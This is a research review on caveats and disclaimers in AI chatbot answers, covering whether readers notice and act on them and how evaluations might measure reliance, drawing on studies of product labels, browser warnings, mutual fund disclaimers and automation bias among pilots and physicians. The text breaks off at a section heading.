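# Caveats in AI answers: whether readers notice them, and how evaluations should score them

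## What counts as a caveat, and what does it mean to register one?

A caveat in an AI answer is any statement, mark or notice indicating that the answer may be wrong, incomplete or unsuited to the reader's purpose. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to continue it plausibly. They sometimes produce false statements that read as fluently as true ones, which researchers call hallucinations. Developers try to make hallucinations rarer, and they also warn readers about them, either inside the answer or underneath it. People who evaluate AI systems can see whether an answer contains a caveat, but not whether it would change what any reader thinks or does.

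Health is a common case. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, cite a poll in which 32% of US adults had used general-purpose chatbots for health information or advice in the past year. Suppose that someone who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure asks a chatbot which painkiller to use for a sore back, and gets this invented answer:

> Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make lisinopril work less well, so paracetamol is probably the better choice. Adults can take up to 4 grams in 24 hours. Check that limit with a pharmacist, because it may be lower if you weigh under 50 kg. This is not medical advice.
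>
> *AI can make mistakes.*

The last line is a general notice, a fixed warning that the interface shows with every answer. "This is not medical advice" is a disclaimer, a sentence inside or beside an answer that limits the answer's authority. "Probably" is a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens a claim, and so is "I'm not sure, but". The sentence about the pharmacist is a claim-specific caveat because it identifies the doubtful part of the answer. It also gives a reason for the doubt and something to do about it.

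These categories overlap. A hedge on a single claim partly serves as a claim-specific caveat, and a disclaimer that a model appends to every health answer differs from a general notice mainly in its position. It is more useful to distinguish them by how much they tell the reader about the particular answer. A general notice is the same under a right answer and a wrong one, so it cannot help readers tell the two apart and can at most make them warier of both. The pharmacist sentence can help, provided the model has attached the doubt to the claim that warrants it.

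### From the screen to a decision

To register a caveat is to notice it, understand it and take it into account in one's belief about the answer. Researchers who study product warnings split this process into stages, often using the Communication–Human Information Processing (C-HIP) model, which the psychologist Michael Wogalter developed with colleagues. In the version in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002), a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver, where it must pass through attention, comprehension, attitudes and beliefs, and motivation before it reaches behaviour. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter, 2010) describes a later version that divides attention into switching it to the warning and keeping it there, and that puts memory alongside comprehension.

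The person with the sore back first has to notice the pharmacist sentence, although the dose they wanted comes just before it. They then have to read it to the end, understand that a lower limit could mean they are about to take too much, and believe that this applies to them. Later, at the bathroom cabinet, they have to remember it and act on it by finding a pharmacist to ask. Noticing depends partly on salience, which is how strongly something stands out from its surroundings. Wogalter and colleagues list large bold print, high contrast, colour and borders among the things that raise it. Mayhorn and Wogalter add that the surroundings and the receiver's characteristics affect every stage. In a chat window, the answer itself is the main thing that draws attention away from the caveat.

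*A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* says that processing can stop at any of these stages. Computer security researchers used this idea to improve their warnings. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) recounts that early studies found the security warnings then in use generally failed to protect people. Researchers identified the C-HIP stage at which a warning was failing and redesigned it accordingly, and warnings that interrupt the user became standard in all the major browsers.

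The losses at each step compound. If 80% of readers notice a caveat, 80% of those read it, 80% of those understand it and 80% of those believe it, only about 41% get through all four steps (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Adding memory and action at the same rate lowers the share to 26%. These numbers are invented, but persuasion research has long used this structure. The psychologist William McGuire counted twelve steps, each depending on success at all the earlier ones. The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm* compares a campaign built this way to a chain that is no stronger than its weakest link. That comparison understates the loss, because the share of readers who complete every step is far lower than the 80% who succeed at each one.

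The benefit also depends on which step is improved. If only 20% of readers notice the caveat, and 80% of those who reach each of the other three steps complete it, about 10% of readers complete all four. Raising the share who notice to 80% would quadruple that. Making the wording clear to everyone who reads the caveat would raise it only from 10% to 13%, and an experimenter who tested the new wording on a group in which so few notice the caveat might well conclude that wording makes no difference.

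This calculation works only if each percentage is a share of the people who passed the step before. If four separate studies each found that 80% of *all* readers passed one step, the share passing every step could be anywhere from 20%, if each step lost different people, to 80%, if the same people failed every step. The calculation also assumes that people go through the stages in order, which they don't always do. People pay less attention to a warning the more they see it (habituation), but Wogalter and colleagues point out that a familiar warning can still remind them of what they already know about the hazard. Someone who never looks at the line under the chat window may still know that chatbots make mistakes.

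### How researchers measure each step

Eye tracking comes closest to measuring whether readers notice and read a caveat. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, tracked the gaze of people reading news articles, some of which opened with a statement about AI's part in producing them. Such a statement resembles a caveat, but it gives the text's origin and leaves the reader to infer the risk. The researchers told the 40 participants, a campus sample tested in a laboratory, to read the statement before the article. Six of them (15%) later said they had not noticed it or had not read it in at least one session.

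The gaze data are harder to interpret. Readers who got a one-line statement spent about 19% longer with their eyes fixed on the page than readers who got a detailed one. Prajod and colleagues suggest that the short statement made readers wonder about AI's role without explaining it, so they searched the article for clues. That may be right, but the measurement covered both the statement and the article, and longer fixation could also reflect interest, confusion or slow reading.

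Recall tests ask people afterwards what they saw, ideally without warning them beforehand. In an experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults chatted with a bot that argued for a policy. One group saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated, and 97.8% of that group correctly recalled it. In the control group, which saw no label, 29.5% also reported seeing one. People evidently fill in what they would expect to have seen, so a recall figure means little without a comparison group that never saw the caveat. The usual correction for guessing barely changes the 97.8% figure, but if half of readers claimed to remember a fainter notice, the same false-memory rate would bring genuine recall down to about 29%.

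The other weakness is that the label had no discernible effect, though nearly everyone remembered it. Support for the policy rose by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw the label and by 12.6 points among those who did not. A third group also read that the bot had instructions to persuade them, and their support shifted by only 6.3 points, so the outcome measure could detect an effective disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr attribute the plain label's lack of effect to participants already knowing what it disclosed: in every group, 98 to 99% knew they had been talking to an AI. Readers can notice, understand and remember a caveat without changing their views, because they already knew the information in it.

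Belief ratings are meant to measure that step directly. Zhou and colleagues showed 116 US adults sample health conversations with only the notice "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the window, where ChatGPT and Gemini put theirs. Another 384 first worked through a set of cards explaining particular risks, with examples. Average trust in chatbots for health information was 3.13 out of 5 in the group with the notice and clearly lower, at 2.73, in the group with the cards. Average confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot for health needs was 3.97 with the notice and 3.85 with the cards, a difference small enough to be chance. The people who saw the cards were warier but felt no better able to judge when to be wary, which the trust scores alone would not show. Because the conversations were scripted and nobody had to act on an answer, the ratings also don't show what these people would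 do with a real one.

Asking more rating questions does not help much. Wogalter and colleagues report that people's ratings of how hazardous a product is, how likely and severe an injury would be, and how careful they would be all correlate strongly, so the questions seem to measure much the same thing.

Checking is better evidence than an opinion because it is behaviour, but it can also mislead. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in a chatbot's responses and logged every click, scroll, keystroke, copy and paste as 77 people used it to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The people who adopted the most errors tended to skip the task instructions and paste whole sections at once. Some of them, however, hesitated over a wrong response and asked the chatbot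 a follow-up question before adopting the error anyway. A count of follow-up questions would class these people as careful, while their final answers would look the same as those of people who pasted without thinking. Neither measure would show that they had doubted the response and then dropped the doubt, apparently because they took it to the chatbot that had made the error.

### Reliance, and when it is appropriate

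Wogalter and colleagues regard observed compliance in real settings as the ideal test of a warning. They concede that cost and risk rule it out in most situations, so they recommend combining several weaker measures in the hope that the results agree. For AI answers, the closest equivalent to compliance is a change in reliance. A person relies on an answer when they let it affect what they decide or do. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that reliance is an action, not an attitude, since a person can distrust a chatbot and still follow it to save time. Overreliance is relying on a wrong answer, and underreliance is disregarding a right one. They name automation bias as one cause of overreliance. It is the tendency to follow automated advice without looking for evidence against it or giving that evidence weight.

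Final decisions are an imperfect record of reliance. If the person with the sore back takes paracetamol, the chatbot may have persuaded them, or they may have meant to take it all along. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two measures that deal with this by asking for an answer before the advice arrives as well as after. Switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. Weight of advice suits numerical estimates and is the distance a person moved divided by the distance to the advice:

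weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 200, sees the AI's answer of 300 and settles on 250 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Both measures require a first answer, and people who turn to a chatbot because they have no idea don't have one.

Appropriate reliance means relying on right answers and not on wrong ones, so a lower rate of reliance doesn't prove improvement. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and separates it from the person's ability to tell situations apart. In an invented example, 80 of 100 answers are right and 20 are wrong, and a reader follows 90% of each kind, or 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. A caveat then makes the reader warier, so that they follow 60% of each,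 or 48 right and 12 wrong. Overreliance has fallen by a third, but the reader has avoided six wrong answers by also rejecting 24 more right ones, and is no better at telling which is which. If the caveat had instead cut the wrong answers followed from 18 to six and left the 72 right ones unchanged, the reader would have become better at telling them apart. A simple count of how often people follow the AI would not show which of these changes had occurred.

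A related idea, calibration, is the agreement between the confidence someone states or feels and how often they are right. A well-calibrated reader who feels 70% sure of each of a hundred answers is right about 70 times. Ibrahim and colleagues propose testing behaviour the same way, by planting errors in AI answers and plotting how often people rely on the answers against how often the answers are correct.

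### What existing studies leave unmeasured

Most research on AI advice looks only at whether people rely on it. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish skepticism, verification and reliance, which they think existing studies often conflate. Skepticism is recognising that a response may be inaccurate or may need checking. Verification is checking it against another source. This can fail, as when someone looks up the paracetamol limit on a page that gives only the standard 4 grams and misses the problem. Reliance is whether the response affects the decision. People may doubt an answer and still use it, or reject it without checking it.

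Blanchard and colleagues set out to review evidence on chatbots that give information on an organisation's behalf, such as a company's customer service bot. They found few direct studies, so they drew on related work, including studies of AI-assisted search, medical questions, consulting tasks and maze-solving. All 18 studies in their table examine reliance. Ten examine only reliance, six also examine verification, and two also examine skepticism. None covers both skepticism and verification, so none follows a reader from the first doubt to the decision. When a caveat leaves reliance unchanged, researchers who measured only reliance cannot tell whether readers missed the caveat, doubted the answer but did not check it, or checked and failed to find the error, and a designer would need to fix something different in each case.

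User satisfaction can't replace the missing measures. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people found AI search more satisfying even when their decisions were less accurate.

They judge general warnings to be among the easiest measures for an organisation to deploy, with "the weakest and most mixed effects" of those reviewed. Features that make checking easier, such as source citations, had more reliable effects, and descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail looked promising on limited evidence. Only three of the 18 studies tested a general warning or disclaimer, so the evidence for the verdict on warnings is narrow. The table lists all three as examining only reliance, so the step at which such warnings fail mostly has to be inferred. There is a hint in one of the three, by Spearing and colleagues, where discrediting AI as a source made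 people more skeptical of AI in general, but specific false claims from an AI influenced them as much as before.

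## What does research on product and software warnings show?

Some experiments on product warnings recorded separately whether people noticed, read and followed the warning. Strawbridge (1986), in *The influence of position, highlighting, and imbedding on warning effectiveness*, gave 195 people an unfamiliar consumer product to use and observed whether they followed the warning on its label. Strawbridge then asked them whether they had noticed the warning, whether they had read it and, if they had failed to notice, read or follow it, why.

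The warning section was at the top, middle or bottom of the label, with or without highlighting. The critical information came either at the start of the section or after a superfluous statement. Strawbridge called the second arrangement embedding. Another group got a label with no warning section and the critical information in the directions for use.

In every condition, fewer people read the warning than noticed it, and fewer still complied. Even in the best condition, fewer than half complied. Embedding significantly reduced compliance because people stopped reading before they reached the critical information. Neither position nor highlighting changed compliance, but if participants were split evenly, each of the 13 groups had only 15 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

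A chatbot embeds its caveat in the same way if it puts "This is not medical advice" before the sentence about asking a pharmacist. Readers who recognise the disclaimer may assume the rest is standard wording too and miss the dose limit that applies to them.

### Warnings inside the instructions

In Strawbridge's experiment, some people who read the critical information in the directions forgot to act on it while using the product, even though they could recall all of it afterwards. This happened far less often when the information had its own section, perhaps because this made it more memorable.

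The University Record's *Product warning labels* describes hidden-camera experiments in which 82% of participants read safety information when it was in a product's directions, compared with 48% when it was in the warning section. The researcher, Frantz, told participants that the study was about background music and household tasks, then filmed them as they unclogged a sink with drain cleaner and applied wood sealant to a plant stand.

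These findings are compatible, since more people may read information in the directions, while those who read it in a separate section may remember it better. At Frantz's reading rates, putting the information in the directions would still produce more compliance overall unless forgetting made people who read it there less than about 59% as likely to act on it as those who read it in a separate section (48 ÷ 82).

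Frantz also found that explicit precautions more than doubled compliance. "Open a window" worked much better than "use in a well-ventilated area", which leaves people to decide whether the room is ventilated well enough and what to do if it isn't. Similarly, "Check important information" leaves a chatbot's reader to decide which information is important and how to check it.

### What reviews of label research conclude

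Experiments like these are hard to turn into general rules. In *Hazard Communication*, Sattler, Lippy and Jordan (1997) reviewed the research for the US workplace safety agency and found that much of it relied on people's opinions of a label or their guesses about what they would do. Many studies used college students instead of workers who handle hazardous chemicals, and few measured behaviour. Kotwal and Lerner, whose earlier review they quote, called the findings on labels "often contradictory".

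On attention, they concluded that placement is one of the main influences on whether a warning works, which makes Strawbridge's null result for position look less general. Pictures, colour and icons helped people respond faster, but borders, a common way of making a warning stand out, did not. In two experiments by Godfrey and Laughery, the more hazardous people thought a household product was, the more likely they were to look for a warning. This is a problem for chatbots, because an answer about painkillers doesn't look as dangerous as a bottle of drain cleaner.

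Sattler and colleagues distinguish readability, the school grade needed to read a text, from comprehensibility, which is whether the intended readers understand it well enough to act. A warning about incompatible chemicals can use simple words and still fail to explain what incompatibility is. Chemical workers may understand a warning that firefighters with the same education do not. Telling people just once what a warning picture means can greatly improve their understanding of it.

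Even people who understand a warning may drop it from short-term memory because it seems familiar. Sattler and colleagues also report that people comply less when they are more stressed, and that the perceived severity of the consequences strongly influences what people intend to do.

Design guidelines commonly recommend that a warning contain a signal word such as "danger", a statement of the hazard, its consequences and a way to avoid it. According to the review, this advice comes mainly from studies of which labels people prefer, and some warnings probably don't need all four elements. A longer, more complete caveat may therefore get higher ratings without changing behaviour, and Strawbridge's result suggests that the extra text could make the caveat less effective.

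### Browser warnings that people heeded

Software lets researchers observe behaviour on a much larger scale. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed about 25 million security warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed to people who had agreed to share usage data. The warnings filled the page, so users had to either leave or click through.

Browsers show malware warnings for sites that distribute harmful software and phishing warnings for sites that try to trick people. They show SSL warnings when they cannot verify a site's identity, which may mean an attack but often means the server is misconfigured.

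Users clicked through 7% of malware warnings in Firefox and 23% in Chrome. For phishing warnings, the rates were 9% and 18%. Users clicked through SSL warnings more often, at 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. So they heeded most warnings of every type except Chrome's SSL warning, although many security experts had assumed that users ignore such messages.

Earlier laboratory studies had found warnings much less effective. Akhawe and Felt attribute the difference partly to better warnings and partly to the laboratory setting. In a study by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, 46% of participants said they had clicked through the warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. An experiment on AI caveats could have the same problem if participants assume that researchers wouldn't let a study harm them.

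The older designs also included passive indicators, which show a site's status without interrupting the user. Whalen and Inkpen tracked the eyes of 16 people as they browsed normally, and none looked at the lock icon that marked a secure connection. Egelman and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people. Among those who clicked the links, the attack succeeded 90% of the time with Internet Explorer's passive warning, 45% with its active warning and never with Firefox's active warning. The line beneath a chat window is much more like the passive indicators than the full-page warnings that Akhawe and Felt studied.

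#### What click-through rates leave out

Someone who clicks through a warning may have ignored it, or may have read it and decided that it was a false alarm. To get past Firefox's SSL warning, users had to open a dialog with a pre-ticked box to remember the exception permanently. Akhawe and Felt found that users unticked the box 21% of the time, which suggests that at least some were thinking about their choice and were still wary of the site.

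Requiring more clicks to dismiss a warning did not seem to help much. Chrome users bypassed malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox users did, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox only one. Akhawe and Felt, who did not design their study to test this, suggest that people decide once, when they see the warning, and that further clicks rarely change their minds.

Hardly anyone opened the explanations behind links. People clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings, and nobody opened Firefox's "Technical Details". Chrome described the specific error in the main text of the warning, and the share of users who clicked through ranged from 57% to 82% depending on the error. Firefox described the error in a later dialog, where 80% to 88% of users went ahead for each of the common errors. The browsers differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests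 that details affect decisions mainly when people see them before they decide.

Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning, using visual cues to promote the safe choice, and the share of people who heeded it in the field rose from 37% to 62%. Making the safe button more prominent can change what people do without teaching them anything about the risk, so higher compliance is weak evidence that they understood the warning better.

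### Does repetition make people stop looking?

Chrome's SSL warnings offer some evidence of habituation, because some errors were much more common than others. A site proves its identity with a digital certificate, and the browser objects if it does not trust whoever issued the certificate, if the certificate belongs to a different address or if it has expired. The most common error had the highest click-through rate and the fastest clicks:

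| Error | Share of Chrome's SSL warnings | Click-through rate | About half clicked through within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Name mismatch | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired certificate | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

Akhawe and Felt interpret this as a sign of warning fatigue and recommend that designers limit how many warnings people see. The pattern fits that explanation, but they observed different errors across many users and did not follow individuals as they saw the same warning repeatedly. Warnings about expired certificates might also get more attention because they are surprising, since they often appear on sites that used to work normally.

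People may also have a rational reason for ignoring warnings. Earlier research had found that 20% of the thousand most popular SSL sites triggered false warnings because of misconfigured servers. People who have clicked through many such warnings without apparent harm may have learned that the warnings are usually wrong. If so, they could notice every warning and still give it only as much weight as their experience suggests it deserves.

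If readers have stopped seeing a notice that appears with every AI answer, changing its appearance might get them to notice it again. But if they have learned that it appears whether or not anything is wrong, a new colour gives them no reason to treat it differently.

Familiarity with a product can have a similar effect to familiarity with its warning. Conzola (2003), in *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness*, describes a "familiarity effect", in which people who know a product are less likely to notice, read, recall and follow its warnings. In his own experiments, though, advertising made products seem more familiar but did not affect how well people recalled the warnings. A feeling of familiarity may matter less than a history of safe use, which regular chatbot users also build up.

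Repeated warnings can also distort click-through rates. By default, Firefox remembered when a user had chosen to proceed to a site, while Chrome showed its warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times. Firefox would record one click-through for two warnings, or 50%. Chrome would record nine for ten, or 90%, for the same behavior. An evaluator who counts how often people ignore a caveat needs to know how often the same people saw it.

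### The disclaimer in mutual fund advertisements

Mutual fund advertisements are more like AI answers because their disclaimer is about how far to trust information in the same text. Fund companies like to advertise high past returns, but funds that beat their peers generally don't keep doing so. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) therefore requires these advertisements to warn that past performance does not guarantee future results.

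Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010), in *Worthless Warnings?*, found the SEC's warning completely ineffective. Each participant saw one version of an advertisement for a fictional fund, with warnings that differed in strength and prominence (Taha, 2019, *Exploiting Pre-Existing Beliefs*). People who saw the SEC's warning expected returns just as high as people who saw no warning did, and were just as willing to invest.

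A stronger version of the warning did better. It told readers not to expect the advertised performance to continue and said that strong past performance is often a matter of chance, as quoted in Newall and Parker's *Improved Mutual Fund Investment Choice Architecture*. Even this warning did not entirely dissuade the more than 500 students in the experiment, according to Financial Advisor's *Mutual Fund Ads Called Misleading*. The researchers thought the experiment probably overstated the effect of warnings, because students in a study read advertisements more carefully than someone leafing through a magazine.

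Taha argues that the standard wording may even support the mistaken belief, because saying that past returns don't *guarantee* future ones suggests that they are usually a good guide. *Fooled by Success* (Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen, 2021) found that people do read it this way. In its first experiment, with 167 participants, 81% of those who had seen the disclaimer later recognised it, compared with 7% of those who had not. The disclaimer had no effect on which fund participants preferred. When they rated possible meanings of the disclaimer on a nine-point scale, the idea that past performance is "a helpful but uncertain indicator" averaged 7.0, and the idea that it is completely irrelevant averaged 4.3. Participants had noticed the disclaimer and understood its ordinary meaning, but that meaning was too weak to change their choice.

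A second experiment varied the position and wording of the disclaimer. Moving it from the bottom of the advertisement to the top did not change how likely people were to buy the fund. Telling them that research had shown past performance to be irrelevant lowered the average likelihood from 6.6 to 5.7 out of 9. Yet only 61% of people recognised this stronger disclaimer afterwards, compared with 81% for the standard one, so the less effective wording would have scored better on a test of recognition alone. Part of the gap arose because the standard sentence is well known and some people claimed to have seen it when they had not.

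Beliefs also changed more clearly than investments. In a third experiment, Johnson and colleagues showed 70 people one fund with eight quarters of rising returns and another with four. The strong wording raised agreement that past performance is irrelevant from 3.0 to 5.7 out of 9 and removed the average preference for the fund with the longer run. But when participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between the two, they put $541 into that fund after the strong wording and $604 after the standard one. With 35 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

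Newall and Parker had 1,003 Americans choose among four funds in which higher past returns came with higher fees, and paid a larger bonus for choosing lower fees. With the standard disclaimer, 12% chose the cheapest fund. With a sentence explaining that some people invest by past performance but low-fee funds have the best future results, 21% did. About four in five still did not choose the cheapest fund, even when given a reason to look at fees instead of past returns.

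Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton also found that the standard disclaimer helped neither experienced investors nor people who had never invested to choose funds with lower fees. The sentence about low-fee funds did help the people who had never invested.

A broader review, Green and Armstrong's *Evidence on the effects of mandatory disclaimers in advertising* (2012), examined 18 experiments and found mandated messages ineffective or harmful in the 15 that looked at perceptions, attitudes or decisions. The fund experiments support a narrower conclusion, because people responded to some alternative wordings even when the mandated sentence failed.

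### How far do these findings apply to AI answers?

A product warning usually names a known hazard and often a way to avoid it. Drain cleaner still clears the sink when the user follows the advice to open a window. A caveat in an AI answer casts doubt on the answer itself, so a reader who takes it seriously has to give up some of the answer's value or spend time checking it. That gives the reader a reason to discount the caveat, while the person using drain cleaner has no similar reason to discount the warning.

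What counts as success is also less clear for caveats in AI answers than for malware warnings. Nearly all malware warnings are correct, so Akhawe and Felt can treat a click-through rate near zero as ideal. A caveat, however, may accompany a correct answer that the reader should use. SSL warnings are a better comparison because many of them are false alarms. Akhawe and Felt report that some people want SSL warnings to deter everyone, while others want them to give users enough information to recognise a false alarm and continue. The second aim makes more sense for AI answers because it corresponds to appropriate reliance.

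The fund experiments apply better to AI answers because they also concern belief in a text, but the strong wording that worked there has no obvious equivalent in a general notice. Johnson and colleagues could tell every reader that past performance is irrelevant because they regarded that as broadly true of mutual funds. "This answer is probably wrong" would be false for most answers from a good model, so a notice that has to be true of every answer can say only that the answer might be wrong. That is about as weak as saying that past performance guarantees nothing.

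Unlike a printed label, a chatbot can write the warning for the particular answer. It could include the precaution in the dosing instruction: "up to 4 grams in 24 hours if you weigh at least 50 kg, and ask a pharmacist for your limit if you weigh less". Frantz's results suggest that more people would read it there. But it would also look less like a caveat, so an evaluator who searched the answer for disclaimers and hedges might give it no credit.

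## Why do people follow automated advice after being warned?

Pilots, radiologists and power plant operators worked with fallible computer advice long before chatbots existed. Psychologists who studied this kind of work found that automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error occurs when someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. A commission error occurs when someone follows wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

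A chatbot can cause both omission and commission errors. If it answered the question about back pain without mentioning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, a reader who then took ibuprofen would make an omission error. A reader who weighs 45 kg and takes 4 grams of paracetamol because the chatbot gave that limit would make a commission error. Claim-specific caveats help mainly with commission errors, because a caveat can't be attached to a claim that the answer leaves out.

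People who follow wrong advice despite a caveat may not have seen the caveat. They may also have seen it but found the advice more convincing, or believed it but decided that checking would take too much time or effort.

### The simulated-flight experiments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. The 80 participants, all students, used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point.

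Half of the participants had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while people without it missed only 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and people followed 3.92 of them on average. Only one person followed none, and 23% followed all six. Even so, people with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events overall, compared with 84 for people without it.

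Of the 40 people with the aid, 37 later remembered the warning that it was not completely reliable. On average, they thought it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. An evaluator who measured only these beliefs would have concluded that the warning had made people trust the aid too little.

In a second experiment, Skitka varied the warning. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and all were told that the aid could be wrong. Some were told they could check its instructions against the gauges and map, and they followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Others were told they had to check, and they followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. A third group, who learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, followed 2.59. That was clearly fewer than either other group, but still 43% of the wrong instructions.

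Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid, right or wrong, so the prompt resembles a general notice. Neither the prompt nor a second crew member had a detectable effect, and nothing Skitka tried reduced omission errors.

### Attention as the cause

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and traced both errors to attention. When several tasks compete for attention, people shift it away from the one the automation seems to be handling. This usually does no harm, because the automation is usually right, so they learn to monitor it even less. They may also look at the correct instrument without taking in what it shows.

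Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's "must check" group fits that conclusion, but the group that learned about the two errors made about a third fewer commission errors than the group told only that they could check, so training may reduce the bias without eliminating it.

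Divided attention may be a weaker explanation when someone is reading a single chatbot answer, because they have no second task to attend to. It fits better when the answer is one step in a larger job, such as writing a report, and the reader is already thinking about the next step.

### Telling people to stay skeptical

A caveat such as "check important information" is an instruction to be skeptical. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a stronger version of this instruction in four experiments, with 61 people in the laboratory and 70 online. Participants either sorted geometric forms into two types or judged whether images were real or AI-generated. They first worked alone, then with advice that supposedly came from an AI (at least a day later in the laboratory version). The advice initially had a 90% chance of being right, which fell in steps to 45% and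 then returned to 90%.

One group was told to use the advice but stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. The other group was told that the AI was very good, although it might make some errors, and that they should use it.

Peters and Scharlau measured performance with d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which indicates how well someone can tell two categories apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

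If the task is to spot real photographs, the hit rate is the share of real ones a person calls real, and the false-alarm rate is the share of fakes they call real. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of about 2, and someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. Calling more images real doesn't alone improve the score, because it raises both rates.

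With advice, d′ rose by 0.85 in the group told to be skeptical and by 0.89 in the other group. Only one of the four experiments, the laboratory version with geometric forms, showed a benefit from the instruction. One showed no effect, and two showed slightly worse results with the instruction. Across all four, people accepted wrong advice 44% of the time with the instruction and 46% without it. The skeptical group also gained slightly less from correct advice, so the instruction may have made them lose the benefit of some good advice without protecting them much from bad advice.

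The study compared a strong warning with a mild one, since both groups knew that the AI could make errors. Participants had no other source to consult. If they could not tell a real face from a fake one, being more cautious gave them no information about which advice to reject. Instructions to be skeptical might work better when readers can check the advice against another source.

Participants noticed when the advice got worse. Their distrust increased and remained higher after the advice had recovered, yet they reported using it as much as before, and their performance returned to its earlier level. As in the flight experiment, their stated beliefs predicted their behavior poorly.

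### What wrong advice from a language model costs

People who know a lot about AI can still follow its bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

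Physicians who received recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). They were also 18.3 percentage points less likely to put the right diagnosis first. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gaps on the other three were about twice as large as these averages.

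The comparison group received correct advice, so part of the gap could come from that advice helping them rather than from wrong advice misleading the other physicians. A group without AI would separate the two effects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that had such a baseline. Wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below it.

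Asking people for an answer before they see the advice also isolates the harm. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) did this with 46 physicians who answered questions about skin conditions. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with advice from a language model that cited its sources. But in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where the physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer.

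That rate depends heavily on the denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts dropped a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This is much lower than 35%, but the 560 include assessments where the AI was right. On the same basis, Chanda and colleagues' 17 reversals would be only 2% of 736 decisions. To measure whether a caveat protects people from errors, an evaluator should use the cases in which the advice was wrong as the denominator.

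Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the later ones.

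Laboratory results may, however, exaggerate the problem. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, in which researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show how these physicians would respond to a wrong assessment.

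### Conversational style and a button to check

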